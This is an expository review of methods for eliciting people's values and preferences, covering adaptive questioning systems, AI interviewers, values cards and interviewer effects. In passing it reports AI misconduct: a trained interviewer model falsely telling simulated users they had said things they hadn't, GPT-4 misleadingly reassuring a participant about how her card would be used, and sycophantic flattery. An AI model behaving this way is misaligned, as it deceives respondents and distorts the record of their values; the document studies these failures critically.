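Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, did carry out the calculation, and took the missing inputs from data about earlier users. Their system, CAPE, relies on the fact that preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. It works in five steps:

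1. The researchers collect complete preference profiles for many users. A profile covers about 15 criteria for each problem, such as humour or formal definitions, though a typical user cares about only two to four of them.
2. They fit a statistical model in which a hidden variable *z* explains why preferences go together. In the simplest version, *z* is one of a few user types, each with its own typical answers. The version behind the main results uses linear regression to predict each preference from the others.
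3. For a new user, the program calculates how much each possible question would reveal about *z* and asks the most informative one. In some tests it instead asks about the preference it is least sure of.
4. It updates its beliefs after each answer. With user types, the probability of a type is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that this type would give each answer so far.
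5. After five questions, it predicts all the other preferences by averaging over the types, weighted by how likely each now is. A language model, GPT-4.1, then writes an explanation to fit the whole profile.

For one problem, explaining why someone might walk to work instead of driving, CAPE first asked two simulated users whether they liked a conversational tone. One did, so it asked her about humour next, while the other strongly disliked it, so it asked him about formal definitions. With five questions per user, it found all three preferences that mattered to each.

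The researchers compared CAPE with a language model they trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each conversation for how well the final explanation suited the user. They also tested an untrained model and a method that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences. The scores below show how far each method got from a generic answer (0%) to one based on the user's true profile (100%).

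| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

CAPE's five questions added about five percentage points compared with using the average preferences. Its lead over reinforcement learning was larger, 80.8% to 68.5%, but the reinforcement-learning model did worse on average than asking nothing. In mathematics, that model asked every user the same questions whatever they answered.

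The choice of questions contributed even less. CAPE's explanations scored only 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale when it asked questions in random order than when it used the best selection method. Choosing well saved about one question in six. Most of the benefit came from information about which preferences tend to go together, which let the program infer much from almost any answer.

An interviewer that works this way fills in much of a person's profile from what other people have said. The woman pays for a gym and says health matters to her, and most people like that presumably don't mind exercising in front of strangers. A program could therefore confidently and wrongly predict that she doesn't mind either, without asking her. Bose and colleagues warn that the learned patterns could also carry social biases.

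### A stopping rule tested on real answers

CAPE always asks five questions, and its users were simulated. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 5,652 Americans and Britons to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The program learned from most of these people how answers to different questions are related. It then questioned people it had not seen before by looking up their survey answers.

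At each step the program chose the question that it estimated would reveal the most about the person's answers to other questions. It stopped when the estimate for the best remaining question fell below a set fraction of the estimate for the first. On average it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire but still achieved 94% of the improvement in prediction that it got from all of a person's answers. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42%.

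Much of a values questionnaire is therefore repetitive, at least for predicting other answers to the same questionnaire. The improvement was modest, however. In one test, using a person's own answers instead of someone else's raised prediction accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. The program also chose from fixed statements with two or three possible answers, such as whether religion is important in the respondent's life, so it couldn't ask what a respondent meant by "important".

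### Training a model to ask

Reinforcement learning did badly against CAPE, but it has worked better elsewhere. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find out what picture someone wanted. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The model could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. It then wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it included.

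This reward encourages valuable questions without anyone having to calculate each question's value. The values of all the questions in a conversation add up to how much better the final description is than the one the model would have written without asking, so training for a better final description increases the questions' total value.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

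The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate pictures with the help of both models. People could answer up to 15 questions per picture and stop whenever they liked. They answered 2.81 on average with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's pictures were closer to the originals. They also finished sooner with the trained model, in 440 seconds on average instead of 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers, so the conversations contained more words in total (267 compared with 195). Counting only the questions would therefore overestimate how much effort the training saved.

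The trained model was worse at stopping at the right point. When it controlled whether to ask simulated users another question, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer of the details than when the number was fixed. Training had never left the number of questions to the model, so it had no chance to learn when to stop. Training with simulated users who might lose patience gave no clear benefit, even when the test users were impatient too.

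A single reward at the end also gives little indication of which questions helped. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, therefore reward each question separately. If *bₜ* is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer after question *t*, the question earns

log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁),

or nothing if the probability fell. A question that raises the probability from 2% to 8% earns as much as one that raises it from 10% to 40%. The researchers trained models on the game Twenty Questions. One with 4 billion parameters found the secret word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% when they rewarded whole games. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, managed 14.4%. The researchers report that the skill carried over to customer service and to personalisation.

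Such skills don't always transfer. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a language model that learned from a Bayesian program and then needed 3.4 attempts in a word-guessing game instead of 32. The model learned more from questions chosen for information gain than from random ones, but it could not apply the skill to a new family of tasks.

All of these exercises have a right answer that exists before the first question, such as a secret word or a full description of a photograph. The people in the picture study could even look at the original while they answered. The woman has nothing comparable to consult about her values. If she forms a preference for exercising with her family because the program asked about it, the program will record it as a preference she already had, and its confidence will rise if her later answers are consistent.

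### Simulated users who play along

Models can learn bad habits from simulated users. In another of Bose and colleagues' experiments, the simulated users were cooperative and added a sentence or two to each answer. The model learned to claim they had told it things they hadn't. It began a conversation with a simulated violin maker by saying "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", though he had mentioned no such thing. The model opened all five of its questions with a similar claim and never found out what he wanted. The simulated user didn't object, so nothing in the training discouraged the habit.

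A real respondent might object, but the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many would accept the false statement and even explain it. The record would then contain a value that came from the interviewer, along with the respondent's reasons for it. Bose and colleagues' main comparison avoided this problem because its users answer minimally, but that doesn't make such users realistic. A designer could also search the transcripts for statements that the interviewer attributes to the respondent and check whether she made them.

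Gwern, in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, proposes starting from real people's answers instead. Gwern doubts that a language model can interview well just because someone tells it to, since its training data contain few examples of efficient interviews. It might only imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst. The proposal is to create good examples from psychological tests that many people have already taken:

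1. Train a language model on a large collection of test questions and answers, each labelled with a code for the person who answered. The model learns to predict people's answers, and also to tell from a set of answers who gave them.
2. For each person, search for the order of questions that makes the model recognise the person's code as quickly as possible.
3. Train the model on these sequences, so that it learns to ask informative questions of people it has never met.

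At this point the model can only ask questions from existing tests, so Gwern proposes having it simulate thousands of people based on what it has learned, ask them new questions, and repeat the search. If no question ever appeared twice, the model would have to learn to invent good ones.

Gwern reports no experiment. One attraction of the idea is that it relies on recognising the person instead of a list of types or dimensions. But a question can identify someone without revealing much about her values. The age at which the woman's father had his stroke would help to single her out, but her reaction to the stroke matters far more. This is a minor problem in the first stage, because the questions that distinguish people in tests of personality or morality are mostly about character. It becomes more serious once the model can ask about anything, and questions that identify someone would also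 make the transcript harder to anonymise. The simulated people in the second stage could also share the model's mistaken ideas about how people answer.

### Effort and privacy as costs

In the first example, each question cost the woman 1 whatever it was about. But a question about her father's stroke costs her more than one about whether she owns a bicycle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, separate the effort of answering from the risk of disclosing something sensitive. They also count the benefits in all the later tasks where a program could use the answer. The net value of asking about a preference *m* is

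V(m) = E[Σₖ ΔU(k, m)] − λ × effort(m) − β × risk(m),

where ΔU(k, m) is how much knowing *m* would improve task *k*, and λ and β are the prices of effort and risk. A question that the user refuses to answer still costs effort, but no risk.

Suppose an assistant that books travel doesn't know whether someone prefers an aisle seat. Asking reduces total value by 0.15, and knowing the answer adds 0.05 per flight. Asking therefore loses 0.10 on a single booking, so an assistant that considers only the current booking never asks, however often the person flies. Over four flights, the answer adds 0.20, which outweighs the 0.15 lost by asking. Similarly, knowing whether the woman minds strangers watching her might make only a small difference to one recommendation, but it would affect many later ones.

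Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes and ten tasks such as booking a hotel or arranging a meeting. Their program estimated the net value of each question and stopped when no question had a positive value or it reached its limit for that conversation. It scored 6.76 after deductions for asking questions. A program that considered only the current task scored 6.66, and the difference could be due to chance. Asking nothing scored 6.29, which was better than asking everything (4.92) or letting a language model choose the facts "most worth knowing" (5.63).

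That ranking depends on the penalties the researchers chose. By the same figures, asking everything would have beaten asking nothing if both penalties had been less than about two fifths as large. Nobody measured how much real people mind answering, and some enjoy talking about themselves. A designer who uses such a formula needs to find this out from respondents, for example by offering to stop every few questions and recording when people accept.

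The formula also leaves out the privacy risk of inferences, because it counts risk only when a person discloses something. Programs such as CAPE and VISTA predict answers to questions that they never ask, and a program could infer someone's religion or health from harmless answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a little information about a person may be enough to predict much more. To account for this risk, the formula would have to penalize sensitive inferences as well as sensitive answers, or the designer would have to forbid the program to make such inferences.

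### Values missing from the list

Suppose neither type in the first example fits the woman. She doesn't much care whether she exercises alone or with her family, but she hates strangers watching her. Whichever answer she gives to question A, the program assigns a 90% probability to one type and stops. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, as it would with someone whom the types describe well. So the program can reach low uncertainty even when none of the possibilities it started with is right.

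CAPE, VISTA and the program by Wang and colleagues all depend on lists that someone wrote beforehand. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can extend its list during the conversation. The system helps investors choose between portfolios. By default, it keeps 200 guesses about how much an investor cares about each dimension, such as risk, and each guess implies a ranking of the portfolios. After every answer, the system gives more weight to the guesses that fit that answer.

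The investor can also write freely. A language model then scores how strongly the text bears on each dimension, and the program uses these scores as evidence along with the investor's answers. If the investor mentions a concern that no dimension covers, the language model can propose a new one. The program stops when its guesses have produced largely the same ranking for several rounds. Its estimates of how much the investor cares about each dimension may still be uncertain, but this no longer affects the recommendation much.

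However, the system accepts a new dimension only if it can connect it to recorded features of the options. If the options were gyms, it could add "nobody watching" only if its data included something relevant, such as whether the treadmills faced the street. This makes sense for recommendations, because a concern that the data don't reflect can't help choose between the options. But in an interview about values, the program would drop what the woman had finally managed to say. Tiwari and colleagues have tested the system only on simulated investors, for whom it gave better early recommendations than previous methods but was less stable later in the conversation.

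A simpler safeguard is to ask an open question before stopping, such as "Is there anything that would put you off that I haven't asked about?" Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewer does something similar when a topic seems exhausted. People who used GATE reported that its questions brought up considerations they had not thought of. The formulas can't measure the value of a final open question because nobody can list the possible answers in advance, so a designer has to require it as a fixed rule.

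The program can also check whether its list of types fits the person. If her answers would be unusual for every type on the list, it should ask her to explain them instead of choosing the least unlikely type. This check needs several answers, because either answer to question A would look normal on its own.

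## Turning a conversation into a record of someone's values

An interview produces a transcript, which a doctor, designer or AI system can rarely act on directly. Someone still has to select the passages that matter, name the value they express, state when it applies, and ask the respondent to correct the result.

The woman with the neglected gym membership first blamed a lack of time, then admitted that the people on the treadmills had put her off. A program that selects the first explanation will suggest shorter workouts. If it selects the second, it has to decide what to call her concern, because "privacy" would lead it to suggest exercising at home, while "confidence" would lead it to suggest a beginners' class. It also has to record that the concern is about strangers, since she doesn't mind her daughter watching. Because of choice blindness, asking her "Is this right?" will catch only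 some mistakes.

### Starting from a meaningful story

Laddering and the repertory grid start from options that a person compares, while Joe Edelman starts from a story. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and later helped build the School for Social Design, an online school for product and service designers.

In the school's basic exercise, a small team interviews one person. They ask for a meaningful moment that lasted between five minutes and an hour, because a short episode is easier to examine than a whole year. One member leads at a time, and everyone sorts the person's words into three columns. Suppose the woman describes a Saturday at the pool when her daughter first let go of the side:

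| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Swimming with her daughter |
| What she paid attention to | Signs that her daughter was about to try something frightening |
| Why that felt meaningful | They were both getting braver |

The first interviewer who can join the three entries into one sentence interrupts, and the team checks the sentence with her in three ways:

1. They ask whether she really pays attention to this, when it matters and when it doesn't, and what earlier approach it replaced.
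2. They ask whether she would still do it if any single benefit disappeared. If she would stop swimming with her daughter once it did nothing for her heart, the team has found a means to health and not a value.
3. They ask whether the afternoon would still have been meaningful if she had been there but had paid attention to something else. The sentence passes if she says no.

If someone can only describe a frustrating episode, interviewers can ask what she would have focused on without the obstacle, or how a person she admires would have handled it. The school warns that the admired person may represent something she feels pressured to be. Interviewers may also describe what a value means to them and ask whether it means the same to her. This is riskier because it supplies her with the words.

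The third check helps separate what made the moment matter from what happened to be there. But it requires her to identify a cause, which the stocking experiment suggests people do badly. She might credit her daughter's courage when she was mostly happy to have a day off. Starting from good moments also tends to reveal more about what attracts people than about what they avoid. Her dislike of being watched might never come up, although it explains her empty evenings at the gym better than anything that happened at the pool.

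### From chat to values card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model conduct interviews based on the same idea, a procedure they call Moral Graph Elicitation. Drawing on Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

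The procedure has six steps:

1. The participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask ChatGPT and says what the chatbot should consider in its answer.
2. GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making such choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 can ask what good the rule protects. If the participant is stuck, it can ask for a story from her life or about someone she admires.
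3. GPT-4 checks that the criteria aren't merely means to something else and drafts a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.
4. Before showing the card, the program looks for an earlier participant's card that expresses the same value. If it finds one, the participant sees that card instead and says how well it fits.
5. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person became wiser.
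6. Where a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from the first card to the second and labels it with a context, such as "When advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

The most useful part of the card is its list of what the person attends to. Three people who all say they value honesty may get different cards, because one attends to how strong the evidence is, another to how listeners could misunderstand, and the third to whether the words feel true. A developer can also check a chatbot's reply against such a list more easily than against the word "honesty".

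Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the best card for a context. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D. A direct vote on single cards would lose this information. The method assumes that such judgements can be chained, but the researchers have evidence for this over only one step.

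### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. They offered three deliberately divisive questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

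Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. People whose first message sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. The researchers also ran two exercises with 300 people each on Polis, where people vote on one another's statements, and those participants gave lower ratings on every question about the process. But the Polis users had no interviewer who asked about their lives and thanked them for their answers, and that attention may have pleased people as much as the cards did.

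Feeling represented also doesn't prove that a card is accurate. Participants never had to distinguish their own card from a plausible wrong one, and some approved a card that the program had first written for someone else. Approval doesn't show that a card predicts a person's later choices either, so that needs a separate test.

One complete transcript that the researchers published shows how a card can misrepresent an interview. A Christian participant first said that abortion was murder. When GPT-4 asked about her own life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and thinking mostly of herself. She added that her faith had since matured and she had learned to consider how others would feel. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", asked ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed feelings of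 "loyalty and blessing", which she had not mentioned, and left out her concern for other people.

She accepted the card on one condition, that it apply only to Christians, because she thought it wrong to encourage anyone in a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, since the exercise was meant to build one graph for a chatbot that everyone uses. She objected again, and when GPT-4 asked about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview, but the card it had shown her did not contain her condition. If the chatbot followed that card with a Muslim user, it would do what she had objected to.

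The card format may be partly to blame. On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman distinguishes values, which are ways of living that a person finds meaningful, from norms, which people expect everyone to follow. By that distinction, much of what this participant said was a norm, and a card that lists things to pay attention to has no obvious place for a prohibition. Edelman says that people who start with "abortion is murder" tell a very different story a few minutes later. They may be getting closer to what they care about, but the interviewer also keeps asking for the kind of answer that fits on a card.

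### Who decides what is wiser

The arrows in the graph are more controversial than the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. A may clarify what was important about B, or balance B against other concerns. In the homework case, participants judged that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values aimed at a sense of achievement. They made no such judgment between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which are different goods.

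The researchers prefer this to a vote on values because the most popular value may suit only the most common circumstances, and because people's values improve with experience. They offer one piece of evidence that the graph can find expertise. Among people who said they had had an abortion or considered one, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". Its PageRank position rose as more judgements came in, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. However, only 60 conversations mentioned such an experience, and about 13 of them (22%) produced that card.

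Participants may have judged GPT-4's storytelling rather than the values, since the researchers had instructed the model to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results, and suggest using real accounts of people changing their minds instead. They also point out that the judgements fitted together, with only one small cycle in which the arrows led back to where they started, but a model with consistent biases could produce that pattern too. Researchers could test whether the stories swayed participants by writing equally good ones in both directions, from discipline to curiosity and from curiosity to discipline, and showing each to different people.

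It's also unclear why someone whose value lost should accept the result. The researchers showed participants their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. An appendix describes the 89% as people who endorsed the wiser value over their own, which is a stronger claim because people can consider a procedure fair and still think the majority was wrong.

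Some disagreements don't have a wiser answer that both sides accept. About 4% of the time, Klingefjord and colleagues left such conflicts out of the graph so that the model could use its own discretion. For conflicts that are really about power, they suggest separate models for different groups, or a vote. They also note that the method may work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

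Jim Rutt asked Edelman whether a fixed format for values might covertly include the designers' own. Edelman answered that designers can test a format by checking that it can express many values people already recognise but can't express things that aren't values. The test is sensible, but choosing the examples requires already having decided what counts as a value.

### What the group has done since

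The researchers did not train a model on the graph in the 2024 trial. They gave GPT-4 the winning cards as a demonstration rather than a test, and one researcher asked it for advice about a child who didn't want to take his Ritalin. GPT-4 used different cards as the conversation progressed. A proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, described a plan to produce a dataset, a trained model and a paper within four to six months. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* later listed a large graph built from synthetic data, and an open model trained on it, as funded and in progress.

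The institute's published work has since broadened. In December 2024 it proposed "model integrity", which Lowe describes as training AI agents to act consistently on values that people can inspect. In 2025 it published a plan for market intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much they benefit their customers. It also published *Full-Stack Alignment*, which extends the programme to institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* recounts the 2024 trial and calls structured models of value "still mostly theoretical". It lists as an open question whether values recorded this way can reliably guide AI agents as users would want.

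### Values from ordinary chats

Many people already tell chatbots a great deal about their lives, so a developer might skip the interview and extract their values from old conversations. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how people react to this. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Over about a month, each chatted with "Day", a friendly chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 whose instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent 159 messages on average, about things like work, games and dinner plans. In a two-hour interview, they then judged three things that an AI had made from their chats:

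- a map of the topics they had discussed, grouped under headings such as work and people
- answers to new questions, written as if by the participant
- a chart of 19 values, based on the AI's guesses at how they would answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire

Of the 20 participants, 18 called the map accurate. Several noticed connections they had not made before, though one compared it to seeing only one side of the moon. Participants also recognised themselves in many of the imitations. On questions they had written themselves, they rated the answers based on their chats 4.83 out of 6 for resemblance, compared with 4.62 for answers based only on their questionnaire scores, so a month of conversation added little by this measure. The ratings also combined content and style, so an answer that copied someone's favourite phrases could still score well while getting their opinion wrong.

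The chart did worse. When participants compared the AI's chart with the one from their own questionnaire, without knowing which was which, 15 of 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. The AI matched 30.1% of their answers exactly and came within one point on the six-point scale for 63.6%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and a program that always gave a typical answer would come that close more often.

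Many of the errors came from reading too much into small details, or into the absence of a topic. The AI inferred that one man cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave another man a low score for caring about national security because the subject had never come up. He had rated himself 5 out of 6, but began to think the AI was right after reading its explanation. An interviewer could have asked him about security. A program that can't ask follow-up questions should record that it has no evidence instead of giving a low score.

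Some disagreements revealed mistakes in the questionnaire answers. One participant realised she had misread several questions, and another thought Koreans like herself tend to choose the middle of a scale. But a fluent explanation can also persuade people to give up a correct answer, so their agreement after reading it is weak evidence. Yun and colleagues recommend showing users the chat excerpts behind each inference, reasons against it and how uncertain it is. Users could also give their own view before seeing the AI's.

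By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. These profiles can also cover people who never agreed to be profiled, such as a participant's mother or roommate.

### A reward model for one person

A developer can also do without a card or a chart and have a model read the whole conversation whenever it needs to judge something. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* uses this approach to build a reward model for a single person. In the first of two studies, 21 participants watched a character in a simple computer game pick apples from its own and other characters' orchards, and taught the system what they considered respectful behaviour:

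1. The program groups similar recordings of the game and shows a typical one from each group. The participant says whether the behaviour is respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features she is judging by and suggests others. She responds, and starts again if she has changed her mind.
3. The program asks about the recording it is least sure of. It measures uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1.
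4. To score new behaviour, the model reads the entire conversation and gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is more probable, and 0 otherwise.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a very similar process and explains that knowing which features a person uses helps the reward model evaluate cases that person hasn't discussed. Participants' ideas of respect varied a lot. One considered only whether the character stayed in its own part of the field, while others combined seven features.

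In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. The table shows how often each method agreed with participants' judgements of new cases, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
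| Small neural network trained on 30 judgements from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, although the second was very small. The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, and it did better than the small networks where people disagreed most. Where they agreed more, as they did about the car, a simple network with more examples and no conversation did better.

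The benefit of reflection may come partly from the dialogue changing participants' views. They judged the test cases after the conversation, and several had changed their idea of respect because of the program's suggestions. Unlike the comparison model, the model that read those exchanges could take the changes into account. This is a success if the aim is to help people work out what they think, but it also means the program helped create the views it was then tested on.

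### What each record loses

Each form of record suits some uses better than others. Here is how five of them might look for the woman with the gym membership:

| Record | Example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Values card | "Growing braver together", with a list of moments to look out for | How much the value counts against others, and any rule or exception that doesn't fit the format |
| Weights | Health 0.5, time with family 0.3, not being watched 0.2 | Her reasons, and the range of options for which the numbers hold |
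| Profile | High on caring for others, low on excitement | The circumstances, and whether a low score means indifference or silence |
| Summary | "Wants to stay well for her daughter and dislikes exercising in front of strangers" | Her own words, her doubts, and what the writer chose to leave out |
| Raw transcript | Everything she said | Her tone of voice, her anonymity, and any settled interpretation |

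Weights are the easiest to calculate with, but *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that a ranking can't show that someone puts health first so she can be there for her children. The reason matters when circumstances change. If the woman's daughter moved abroad, an assistant that knew why she wanted to stay healthy might suggest saving for visits, while one that had only the weights would keep recommending the pool.

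Ordinary text can record reasons, but a reader has to interpret it every time. In the paper's example, an AI has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the AI should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. A transcript contains more clues than a single word, but two models could still interpret it differently, and so could the same model on two occasions.

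A card leaves less open, but more than it may appear to. An assistant given a card about looking for moments of courage must still decide what counts as courage in a seven-year-old, and a better card would reduce the number of such decisions without eliminating them. One reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post announcing the 2024 study, argued that the choice of format mainly determines where written human deliberation stops and the model's own common sense takes over. The reader also warned that a model trained too hard to satisfy the stated values could learn to manipulate the people who rate it.

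A designer can avoid some of the losses by combining formats. Each line of the woman's card could link to the passage it came from and show whether she said it herself or the program inferred it. The card could also keep her exceptions in her own words, list the subjects nobody raised, and carry a date, since her views may change. The Christian participant's condition would then have stayed attached to her card. But the links require storing at least parts of the transcript, which makes the record harder to keep anonymous.

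## How an interviewer can change the answers

A well-designed values card can show which words the woman with the gym membership used and which ones a program added. But even her own words may owe something to the interviewer. This can happen in four ways:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading wording | "Wouldn't you feel better if you went more often?" invites her to say yes. |
| A summary accepted too readily | The interviewer says "So your health comes first," and she agrees because it sounds close enough. |
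| Reflection | While explaining why she keeps her membership, she decides she no longer wants it. |
| Persuasion | The interviewer mentions that children copy their parents' habits, and she resolves to exercise more. |

Leading questions and hasty summaries can put a value into the record that the interviewee doesn't hold. Reflection and persuasion can change what she holds, so a record that is accurate at the end of the interview might have been wrong an hour earlier. Leading questions can also change the interviewee herself. In 1981 Russell Fazio and colleagues asked some students questions that assumed they were outgoing, and others questions that assumed they were shy. Afterwards the students described themselves in line with the questions and behaved that way towards a stranger.

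### Leading questions and flattery

*InterviewPlayground* counts a remark as leading if it suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or steers the participant. AI interviewers seem to make few blatantly leading remarks. In *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026), two AI systems interviewed 70 workers about AI in their jobs, and another language model checked the questions. It put only five in the worst category. One was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?", which is a fair follow-up if the participant has just said so. Human interviewers in the British poverty survey often suggested answers, but the coders there used a different standard, so the two results aren't comparable.

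Human experts who read 20 of the transcripts were more critical. They thought one of the systems, also called SparkMe, sometimes asked long or heavily framed questions that could restrict the answers. It scored 3.75 out of 5 for keeping its own assumptions out of the conversation, while the plainer system scored 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. SparkMe did clearly better at following up on what people said (4.00 compared with 2.95). There may be a trade-off, because building on an answer requires interpreting it.

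An interviewer can also lead people by approving of their answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* classified all 428 turns that a voice interviewer took in 15 conversations. The bot just acknowledged the answer in 27% of them and clearly asked for an example or more detail in only 5%. Its acknowledgements were often evaluative instead of neutral. Participants took a paraphrase of their answer as a sign that the bot was listening, but a paraphrase can also add the interviewer's interpretation to the record.

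In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Training can encourage it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people comparing two replies sometimes preferred a well-written one that agreed with them to a correct one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compared replies with five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point, then fell. A developer who chose the level that people trusted most would therefore remove only the most extreme flattery.

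Sycophancy matters in an interview mainly because it leaves the first answer unquestioned. If the woman says she never has time for the gym, a sycophantic interviewer sympathises and never hears about the people on the treadmills. Sycophancy may also make people more certain of their views. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2026 that people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

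### When the question itself has an effect

Asking people about a behaviour can change how often they do it, even if nobody recommends anything. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes one study in which students reported 12% more exercise two months after researchers asked about their intentions. In another, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

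Most effects are smaller than those figures suggest. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person asked such questions did more of the behaviour than about 59% of those not asked. The effect was larger among students and for behaviours that were easy or socially desirable. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) noted that their own review had reached a different conclusion, and judged the case for using the effect in public health limited.

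Much of the evidence also relies on self-reports. In *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, overweight and obese people who had filled in a questionnaire about exercise reported slightly more activity three months later (0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that reached zero). But people who have told a researcher they intend to exercise may be more willing to say later that they did. If the effect on behaviour is real, asking someone about her plans for next month makes her slightly more likely to carry them out, and the interview will then seem to have predicted her behaviour well.

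Questions about reasons can affect values more directly. In 1998 Gregory Maio and James Olson found that people changed their ratings of values after being asked to analyse their reasons for holding those values. They argued that many values are truisms, which people accept without having needed to defend them. This complicates laddering, because an interviewer who asks "Why is that important to you?" is requesting the same kind of analysis.

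### A conversation that changed attitudes for months

Political canvassers have used similar techniques to try to change people's minds. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied 56 canvassers who went door to door in Miami. The canvassers asked voters for their views on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they invited voters to talk about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's experience. Finally, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind. The whole conversation took about ten minutes. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead.

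Across both groups, 501 voters came to the door, and most later answered surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. The conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The two groups still differed after three months. Their support for the law did not differ in the first two surveys, but once the researchers explained the word "transgender" in the question, voters who had had the conversation were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale.

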